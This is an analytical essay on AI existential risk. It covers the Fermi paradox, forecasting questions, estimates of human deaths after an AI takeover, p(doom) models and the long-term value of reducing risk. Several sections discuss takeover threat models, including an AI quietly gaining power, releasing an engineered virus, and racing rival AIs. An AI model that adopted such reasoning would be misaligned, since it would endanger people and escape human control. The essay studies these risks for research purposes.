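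But philosophers disagree about SIA. Its main rival is the *self-sampling assumption*, under which we should reason as though we were picked at random from some class of observers. Grace found that the result depends on the class. If it includes AI systems, we shouldn't expect an AI explosion, because one would create so many of them that we would be very unlikely to find ourselves among the few observers who came before it. If the class includes only humans, we get the *doomsday argument*, that we should expect a disaster because our position in history would be more typical if few humans came after us.

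Grace later compared three such principles, and Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reprints her summary. At most one can be right. Two reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the third, the self-sampling assumption, gives different results in some cases.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* draws a much stronger conclusion from the fact that we see no other civilisations, finding "no good reason to worry about conventional x-risk" (existential risk), though plenty of reason to worry about the Great Filter. It argues that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations like ours before they grow by another five to seven factors of ten. But we might be unique, and in that case the absence of other civilisations gives no reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

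### Could AI explain the silence after all?

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, takes the opposite view. Garrett, an astronomer, suggests that AI usually destroys civilisations within 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. He uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. With optimistic assumptions about life, it reduces to

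*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

where *L* is how many years a civilisation keeps sending signals. If *L* is 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two such civilisations at a time, and it is no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

This explains the absence of radio signals but not the absence of visible machines. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. His explanation works only if the machines are destroyed along with their makers, which could happen if AI weapons started a nuclear war. He also describes a superintelligence killing its makers with a virus, but that superintelligence would presumably survive and could then spread through space.

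Garrett's equation makes the difficulty worse. A factor of 0.01 means that a new civilisation appears every 100 years on average, or 10 million in a billion years. Expanding machines could last long after a civilisation died, while its radio signals would soon pass us by. Each civilisation's probability of producing such machines would have to be less than 1 in 10 million for there to be an even chance that none did. It is hard to believe that AI would fail to expand so reliably. And if life is much rarer than Garrett assumes, as he says many biologists think, AI isn't needed to explain the silence.

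Cotra's milestone suggests that AI could leave a planet empty by killing its makers before it can survive without them. Some AI disasters would then be invisible from Earth, so the empty sky would not be evidence against them. But such disasters could explain the whole Great Filter only if they happened to almost every civilisation.

Other replies question whether we would see the machines. Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if machines crossed the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light, their light would arrive only about 100 years before they did. People can see an empty sky only in places the machines have not yet reached. But many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If fast-expanding machines were common, they would have claimed most available planets long ago, so a civilisation as late as ours would be unusual. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to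 the Fermi Paradox* supposes that AI could travel faster than light, which would remove even the 100-year warning, but known physics does not allow this.

Machines might also be hard to notice. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that an advanced AI would have good reasons to send out small probes to make observations and preserve knowledge, but no need to surround stars with solar collectors. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which Ivliev compares to a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar panels in space. Launching one a year for 10,000 years could send a probe to every star within about 100 light years. Ivliev still takes the lack of any known probe in our solar system as evidence that no such civilisation arose within reach of us.

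That evidence is weaker than the lack of vast structures around other stars, because a small, inactive probe among the asteroids would be very hard to find. Some AI systems might not expand at all. Ivliev cites a 2026 article by the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argues that rational AI advisers might talk civilisations out of expanding for prestige. We can learn less from not seeing AI if we expect it to be hard to see.

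### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

A practical objection to using the later world in this way is that forecasters could not learn from the results in time. Forecasters improve by finding out whether their predictions were right, but nobody will know how fast energy use grows after takeoff until it is too late to use the answer, and after human extinction nobody would be left to check. People have offered Kokotajlo bets on his forecasts, but a bet is little use if the world has changed beyond recognition by the time it pays out.

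A consistency check avoids part of this problem, because a forecaster can discover today that her dates don't fit together. But a consistent forecast can still be wrong, so she also needs evidence that will arrive soon.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find questions that provide such evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They asked each for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. Then they asked which earlier events with at least a 10% chance of happening would greatly change that estimate.

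The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change depending on whether the event happened. The researchers ranked the questions by how much learning the outcome should change the forecasters' beliefs on average.

For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 5%, but say she would raise it to 20% if some event with a 10% chance happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 3.3% if the event doesn't happen, since 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% ≈ 5%. Learning whether the event happened would move her estimate by 3 percentage points on average. For an event that would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the average change would be less than 0.2 points. The researchers used a different scale, but dramatic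 events that almost certainly won't happen also score low on it.

They compared some of their questions with popular ones about AI on two forecasting platforms. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take away the rights or assets of many people in some country? | 3.55% |
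| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible? | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: will efforts to align superintelligence succeed? | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 new questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). Among those with later answers, the new ones were about eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

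These results come from only eight people making quick guesses about distant and unlikely events. All the experts were very worried about AI and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences between the two groups came from expertise or existing views. Learning the answer to even the best question would have given the superforecasters only a small part of what they wanted to know.

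The researchers use "value of information" to mean how far an answer would move someone's beliefs, whether or not she would then act differently. This is different from the value of information for a decision. A funder would still need to ask whether a higher estimate of extinction risk would change her grants.

The ranking gives mixed support for studying the later world. The highest-scoring questions were about AI harming people, and the question closest to economic growth, which was about revenue, scored much lower. But the method shows how a distant scenario can lead to something forecasters can check. For example, forecasters could predict each year how many people will be needed to keep AI systems running, and say in advance how a fall from ten million to one million would change their estimates of extinction risk. If it would make little difference, that would be a reason to study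 something else.

The institute has also put the question about extinction by 2100 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs it with four of the most informative earlier questions, so that people can forecast extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027, checking from 2030 will be too late for many decisions, and the most useful questions will be those answered in the next year or two.

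## Whether people survive an AI takeover and the growth that follows

An AI system that no longer needed people might let them live, kill them deliberately, or ruin the Earth while building something else. Because of that last possibility, forecasts of industrial growth affect estimates of how likely people are to die if AI takes over. Machines that raised energy use on Earth several thousandfold would make most of the planet too hot to live in, unless the AI systems in charge moved the machines into space or the people into shelters.

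### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. He considers only takeovers in which AI systems act flagrantly against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

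| Cause of death | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that makes Earth unlivable | about 30% of people | 15% |
| Killing to take or keep power (if expansion does not cause extinction) | about 25% of people | 5% |
| AI systems that want people dead or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes | about 50% of people | about 25% |

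With a 25% chance of extinction and about 35% of people dying on average in the other 75% of cases, he expects about 51% of people to die overall (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems had no reason to keep people alive. But he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and an 80% chance that a slight reason would be enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance of avoiding mass death from expansion. He raises this to about 75% because the AI systems might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly.

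Several readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated the risk of deliberate killing. One argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that once it had enough robots, releasing an engineered virus would remove the danger. Greenblatt answered that human coups kill surprisingly few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while an AI was still quietly gaining power. Another reader pointed out that coup leaders want a population to rule and trading partners, and an AI might want neither. That weakens the comparison with coups, but not the point about provoking a response. Deaths from deliberate killing depend more on how far the AI's capabilities exceed humanity's than on how fast industry grows.

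### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt expects that even a slight reason to keep people alive would be enough for an AI to do so, because it would use so little of the AI's resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap that lets that fraction of the light through.

To protect people from factories on Earth, the AI would have to slow its expansion as well as leave them sunlight. Any delay would reduce the resources it could reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth intact and building in space instead would probably take less than a year longer. He expects the AI to give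 up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in either case. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might mean giving up a trillionth.

Paul Christiano had reached similar figures two years earlier, in a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's current yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist.

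However, sparing people would take only a tiny share of the resources of an AI system that ruled the universe alone, but it may be ruinous for one racing a rival. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since a lead of a few days might decide who gets most of the resources. Suppose one of two rival systems pauses for a month to build shelters. If machinery doubles every year, the system that paused will have about 6% less than its rival, but if machinery doubles every month, it will have half as much.

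Fast growth also leaves less time to protect people. Most of the warming comes in the last few doublings of energy use, so an AI would have years to build shelters if energy use doubled every year, but only months if it doubled every month. The doubling time matters a lot for survival if AI systems are competing, but much less if one patient system is in charge.

An impatient AI might refuse to wait even without rivals. Greenblatt writes in his notes that an AI would not save people if it cared about them only slightly and a month's delay made it lose much more than a millionth of what it values. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with people.

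### Whether slight concern would be enough

If about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of the reachable universe is still four galaxies, or some 400 billion stars. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that he had confused caring slightly about something with giving it a small share of one's resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

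The disagreement is about how an AI's preferences would work. Suppose sparing people costs a fraction *c* of its total resources *R*. An AI that reserves a share *f* of everything it owns for people will spare them if

*f* > *c*

An AI that compares the value of people, *v*, with what else it could do with the same resources, each unit of which is worth *w* to it, will spare them only if

*v* > *w* × *c* × *R*

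If *c* is a billionth and *f* is a hundred-millionth, people survive under the first rule no matter how large the universe is. Under the second rule, they are less likely to survive in a larger universe, because the AI gives up more to save them.

Greenblatt finds the first kind of preference quite natural. He says that even people who mostly want to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He also asks whether humans in control of the future would destroy a planet of aliens who wanted to be left alone. His critics replied that humans think this way because they are bad at caring about large numbers, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share this fault. One of them calculated that the matter needed to support one person could instead perform about 10³⁹ computing operations every second, which is as many as all of today's computers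 would perform in about 3 billion years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and a long-standing critic of AI development, illustrates the objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send $77.18 to a stranger who asks. The example shows that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would take a tiny share of its resources, but it is weak evidence about humanity's chances. Arnault would need more than $600 billion to give everyone in the world $77.18, so he has to refuse nearly all such requests. An AI would have only one humanity to spare and would have learned a great deal about it in training.

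Both sides agree that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. Soares argues that it could burn plants and animals for energy, take the Sun's light, and stop people from building a rival superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion replied that giving every living person several superintelligent guards would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. This answers the worry about a rival only if the AI has some reason to provide the guards. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano thinks minds form preferences messily, and that there are many ways they could end up caring a little about the civilisation that made them.

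An AI could also care about people in a way that does them no good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. It might also alter the people it preserved, just as even conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. These examples show that slight concern might not give people good lives, but they do less damage to Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, because people survive in several of them.

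### Trade, brain scans and what counts as death

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on trade rather than on AI systems being kind. In the discussion of his notes, he attributed about 60% of the chance of slight concern to trade and 40% to the AI's own values. An AI that expanded into space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do in return.

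A sceptical reader thought that few buyers would want exactly what living people want. Some aliens might pay for perfectly preserved frozen copies of people, and others for a zoo. An AI that did not yet know its customers could scan everyone and decide later what to offer. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death, and that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources.

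Some of the disagreement about the chance of survival is about whether being turned into software or stored as a brain scan counts as death. Two people could therefore predict the same events and report very different chances. Greenblatt does not count it as death if an AI turns people into software and they would accept this on reflection. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brain scans to aliens, but he still describes the future he expects as one in which everyone dies.

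Greenblatt has also revised his estimates, though none of the revisions was based on an experiment. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, and later lowered his estimates. After further thought about his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change.

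### Alive but without power

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, expects people to survive with almost no share of the future. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that humans mistreat animals mainly when the animals are useful, as on factory farms, or when protecting them takes a lot of resources. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people and could protect them with very few of its resources. It would need only about as much goodwill as we would probably have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving them were safe and took almost no effort. Training on human writing might produce that much goodwill. People could then live very well on a tiny allowance of matter and energy, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge.

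Readers thought this outcome needed a delicate balance, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would have some real power if it valued them slightly more. Another reader objected that a superintelligence in a hurry might turn the living world into computers before it had any way to preserve people. Nesov agreed that a stingy superintelligence might not even scan people, and said it could rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He wrote that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

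His forecast that humanity will avoid extinction could come true even if everyone now alive died, because it is about whether a civilisation descended from ours continues. Greenblatt's estimates are about people living today, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly.

### A formal model of doom and growth

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put growth and the risk of extinction into one model. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They calculate it as

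p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a chosen period, and *p*₂ is the probability that it then takes over. *p*₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and *p*₄ is the probability that, if they don't, the AI cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, p(doom) is 0.16 + 0.072, or about 23%.

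The model includes several ways for a takeover to end badly. An AI might ignore people altogether, pursue a measure of welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or produce something it values that is lethal to people. It might stop working and leave people dependent on machines they can't operate. The side effects of growth might also build up. In one version of this last case, the risk of extinction at any moment is proportional to consumption raised to some power. If that power is 1 and consumption grows at 20% a year, the risk doubles about every three and a half years.

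Growiec and Prettner then ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They assume consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 5–40% under a well-aligned AI. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. Under one formula, wellbeing is log *C*, where *C* is consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Under the other, it is 1 − 1/*C*, which can never exceed 1. The table shows the acceptable risk when the planner discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year.

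| Growth after takeover | Wellbeing is log *C* | Wellbeing is 1 − 1/*C* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 21% | 4 in a million |
| 20% a year | 59% | 7 in a million |
| 40% a year | 75% | 7 in a million |

So the speed of growth after a takeover matters a lot to a planner who uses the first formula and hardly at all to one who uses the second.

The tiny numbers in the last column also depend on how much people consume at the start. The published results imply that they already consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. Under the second formula, people who consume that much gain almost nothing from consuming more. If they started at only 50 times the break-even amount, the acceptable risk at 20% growth would be about 0.6%, nearly a thousand times as high.

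Other assumptions make the model hard to apply to the dispute about survival. It assumes that a single AI takes over irreversibly, that explosive growth is impossible while people still make the important decisions, and that energy never limits growth. The calculations behind the table also assume that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. Greenblatt's average instead gives each person an even chance of surviving a misaligned takeover. If that were right, and survivors lived as well as they would have without a takeover, the acceptable risk of misalignment at 20% growth would rise from 59% to 74% under the first formula, and from 7 to 13 in a million under the second. The planner's view of wealth therefore affects the acceptable risk far more than the share of people who survive.

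### Whose choices depend on the answer

For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, whether to support slowing AI down can depend on the chance of surviving a takeover. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of takeover by 5 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 360 million lives on average if a takeover killed 90% of them, but only 100 million if it killed 25%. About 600 million people will die over ten years anyway, and earlier access to safe AI might save some of them. If it would save 200 million, she should favour the delay at a 90% death rate and oppose it at 25%. At Greenblatt's figure of 50%, she would be exactly undecided. The numbers for the benefits of delay and of earlier AI are invented, and the calculation treats survivors under AI rule as no worse off.

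She might also value work that reduces deaths without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts to seize power could kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce those deaths even if AI eventually took over.

The estimate matters much less to people who care mainly about who controls the far future. They lose nearly everything they hoped for whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90%, unless they think an AI-run future would itself be worth a lot. Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, a disagreement of this size probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. Christiano likewise says that whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10% or 90% has little effect on how much he cares about AI risk, partly because he wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation as well as survive. *Losing the Future*, another page of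 Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes the loss as a region of space in which machines harvest every star and nobody is happy about it.

The estimate still affects what campaigners can honestly tell the public. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain when it isn't would scare them into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and doubted that most people would keep those priorities if they thought about it. But a parent deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence can reasonably act on the priorities she has now and want to know her children's chances. The difference between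 25% and 90% may matter more to her than any other figure in the debate.

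## What replaces humanity and how much that changes the stakes

If humanity died out, Earth might never have intelligent life again, or another species might develop it. Alien civilisations or the AI systems that replaced us might settle the planets that people would have reached. The sceptic's third premise is that we already know well enough how such outcomes compare.

Suppose that the future is worth *V* if people avoid a disaster and *W* if they don't. Lowering the probability of the disaster by *d* is then worth

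*d* × (*V* − *W*)

If every disaster would leave nothing of value, *W* is always zero. A larger *V* then raises the value of every project by the same factor, as in the example of programmes P and D. But learning that one disaster has a larger *W* than another could change which one to work on.

### How large the future could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the future in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If the computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century's delay in settling it would prevent about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Even if simulated minds were impossible and each star supported only 10 billion people, delay would prevent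 more than 10 trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the greatest possible total wellbeing (a *total utilitarian*) should care far more about safety than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as raising the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point. He summed up the total utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!" By existential risks he meant those that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

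People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling space, although Bostrom was writing about the loss from settling it late. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the loss from never settling it.

The size of the supercluster matters much less on a *person-affecting* view, which holds that we have duties mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, but people who are never born lose nothing. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He considered this a huge disaster, but one broadly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease.

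On a person-affecting view, settling space can still matter if people alive today might live long enough to benefit from it. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and the benefit to each person might be enormous. Someone with this view would then have to weigh safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it.

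For a total utilitarian, the size of the future affects how preventing extinction compares with reducing poverty, but not which extinction risk to work on first. For someone with a person-affecting view, it may not change either decision.

Bostrom's rule is a complete guide only if every future is either nearly ideal or nearly worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this Dichotomy and rejects it for two main reasons. First, different groups might divide the future's resources, with some resources used well and others badly. Second, Dichotomy fails once we allow for uncertainty about morality and the facts. If many futures lie between the two extremes, planners face the same difficulty as in the choice between policies A and B, where ranking the outcomes was not enough.

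### How long the future could last

Surviving this century is worth less if humanity will probably die out in the next one. Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad uses this point in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that people who think existential risk is high have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it overwhelmingly important.

He starts with a simple model in which each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

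*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

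*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average. With *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and is worth a tenth of a century. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

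The result is very different if the risk soon falls. Some people believe humanity is in a *time of perils*, in which it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v* instead of 5*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, or 200 times as much as before.

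The table shows how the value of the same cut in risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how far the risk falls afterward. The first column applies Thorstad's formula to a period of one century, and the others come from his results.

| Later risk per century | 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
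| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so later safety hardly matters. Thorstad compares humanity to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do everything she can to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she might as well enjoy the time she has.

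Growth can raise the stakes as well. In one of Thorstad's models, a century's value grows with the square of its number, so the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as this one and the hundredth 10,000 times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and 49,950*v* if it is a constant 0.2%. An industrial explosion could raise the value of the future much sooner. If every century after this one were worth 1,000*v* and the risk stayed at 20%, the same cut would be worth 0.02 × (*v* + 4,000*v*), or about 80*v*. But value might rise much less than energy use, especially if people gain little from becoming richer.

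### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make reducing risk now extremely valuable, but he doubts that we have good reason to expect one. If new technology has made the world dangerous, even more powerful technology might make it more dangerous.

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power, and Toby Ord has suggested that it could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk by a large enough factor. For example, a world government would serve only 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population. Unity might therefore make preventing extinction 20 times as important to leaders, but risk may need to fall by a much larger factor.

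Another argument comes from an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In the model, risk depends on how much people consume, *C*, and how much safety they produce, *H*:

risk = *δ* × *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

The constants *δ*, *ε* and *β* set the overall level of risk and how strongly it responds to consumption and safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should put more of their work into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises and then falls towards zero.

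Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections. He says the people most worried about extinction fear AI and engineered diseases, which depend more on new technology than on consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for steering asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it, so some of these people oppose building one. And the model assumes that society divides its resources optimally, while real countries would rather leave others to pay for global safety. A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, suggested that Aschenbrenner's conclusions depend mainly on how quickly safety research reduces risk.

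In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run. Settling space might provide one. If five settlements each had an independent 20% risk of dying out in a century, the chance of losing them all would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But a war, or an AI system that could follow people between settlements, might destroy all five. If such a shared disaster had a 5% chance of happening each century, the risk of losing them all could not fall below 5% per century, however many settlements people built.

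AI itself might end the time of perils, because a single authority with very advanced AI might control every other dangerous technology. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. It is probably the most important reply for people who work on AI risk, because it means a takeoff could determine the level of risk for a very long time.

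This can change which project is best, even for someone who is certain that extinction leaves nothing. Suppose there is a 20% risk of extinction this century. If humanity survives, the risk falls permanently to 0.1% with probability *s* and otherwise stays at 20%. One project cuts this century's risk by 2 percentage points. Another raises *s* by 1 percentage point, for instance by improving the institutions that would govern advanced AI. The second project is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 995*v*, or about 8*v*. The first is worth about 2*v* if *s* is 0.1 and about 10*v* if *s* is 0.5, so it is the better project only when *s* is above about 0.4.

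The numbers are made up, but they show that later risk can change which of two projects ranks higher if one of them also affects how dangerous later centuries are. If both only reduce this century's extinction risk, their ranking stays the same. This matters to total utilitarians and others who care a great deal about future generations. On a person-affecting view, the risk in the 25th century is almost irrelevant, unless people alive now will still be alive then.

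### Another species or another civilisation

Thorstad assumes in his model that human extinction ends everything valuable. But *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* notes that other animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI might eventually settle space without us. It suggests that these civilisations might do worse than humans on average. We might also discover that the universe already contains a great deal of suffering, in which case extinction could remove the people who would have relieved it.

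How long another intelligent species would take to evolve matters much less than whether one would appear at all and how good its civilisation would be. If the future lasts a billion years and the species takes 50 million years to evolve, the delay takes up only 5% of that time. Nobody knows whether such a species would appear or how good its civilisation would be, partly because we have only one example of a species that developed advanced technology.

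The answers would also depend on the disaster. A disease that killed only people would leave apes, crows and octopuses alive, while an AI system that used up the plants, animals and sunlight would not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a civilisation as good as ours would evolve after the disease. *W* is then 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 of *V*, and the loss is 0.715 of *V*. Preventing one percentage point of risk from a disaster that destroyed all complex life would be worth as much as preventing 1.4 points of risk from the disease. That difference would matter to a total utilitarian choosing between two similar projects, but not to someone who cares about humans in particular or only about people now alive.

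Alien civilisations could replace more of the value, and without waiting for evolution on Earth. In a series that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that other civilisations would claim most of the resources in space if humanity didn't. The second is that they would produce about as much value with those resources as humanity would.

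In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he estimates that 84% of the resources a spacefaring humanity would have used would go to other civilisations if we never became one. If those civilisations use each unit of resources *k* times as well as we would, extinction loses

*V* × (1 − 0.84*k*)

If *k* is 1, the loss from extinction is only 16% of what it would be in an empty universe. If *k* is 0.5, it is 58%. If *k* is negative because the aliens would create more suffering than happiness, the loss is greater than it would be in an empty universe.

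Bostrom had noticed this possibility in 2003, when he based his calculation on one supercluster partly because it was harder to be sure that no one else would reach a larger region first. But Riché's 84% is far from established. It is consistent with our seeing no other civilisations only if they are too distant or too new for their light to have reached us, or are hard to see.

The claim that aliens' values would be similar to ours is even less secure. It assumes that our civilisation is probably typical. One critic pointed out that humanity could deliberately make its future better or worse, and asked which version of our future the aliens' future should resemble. Riché answered that this matters little as long as all our efforts would change the value of our future by less than about 1%. He thought the difference could become large if people were much more certain about the effects of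 their actions, for instance if they were choosing the moral values of the first superintelligent AI. That exception covers much of what AI safety researchers hope to influence.

If both of Riché's hypotheses are right, a total utilitarian should pay less attention to whether humanity survives and more to what kind of civilisation it becomes if it does. For example, preventing a percentage point of extinction risk would be worth 0.01*V* in an empty universe but only 0.0016*V* if *k* is 1. A project that made a surviving civilisation 0.3% better would be worth nearly 0.003*V* in both cases, so it would be the worse choice in an empty universe but the better one if *k* is 1. For people with person-affecting views, it makes no difference whether aliens would use distant galaxies after we die.

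### AI systems as successors

AI systems that could maintain themselves might also settle space, and their civilisation might have value of its own. In 2018, Paul Christiano called an unaligned AI (one that isn't trying to do what people want) a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the future with such an AI must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with an aligned one.

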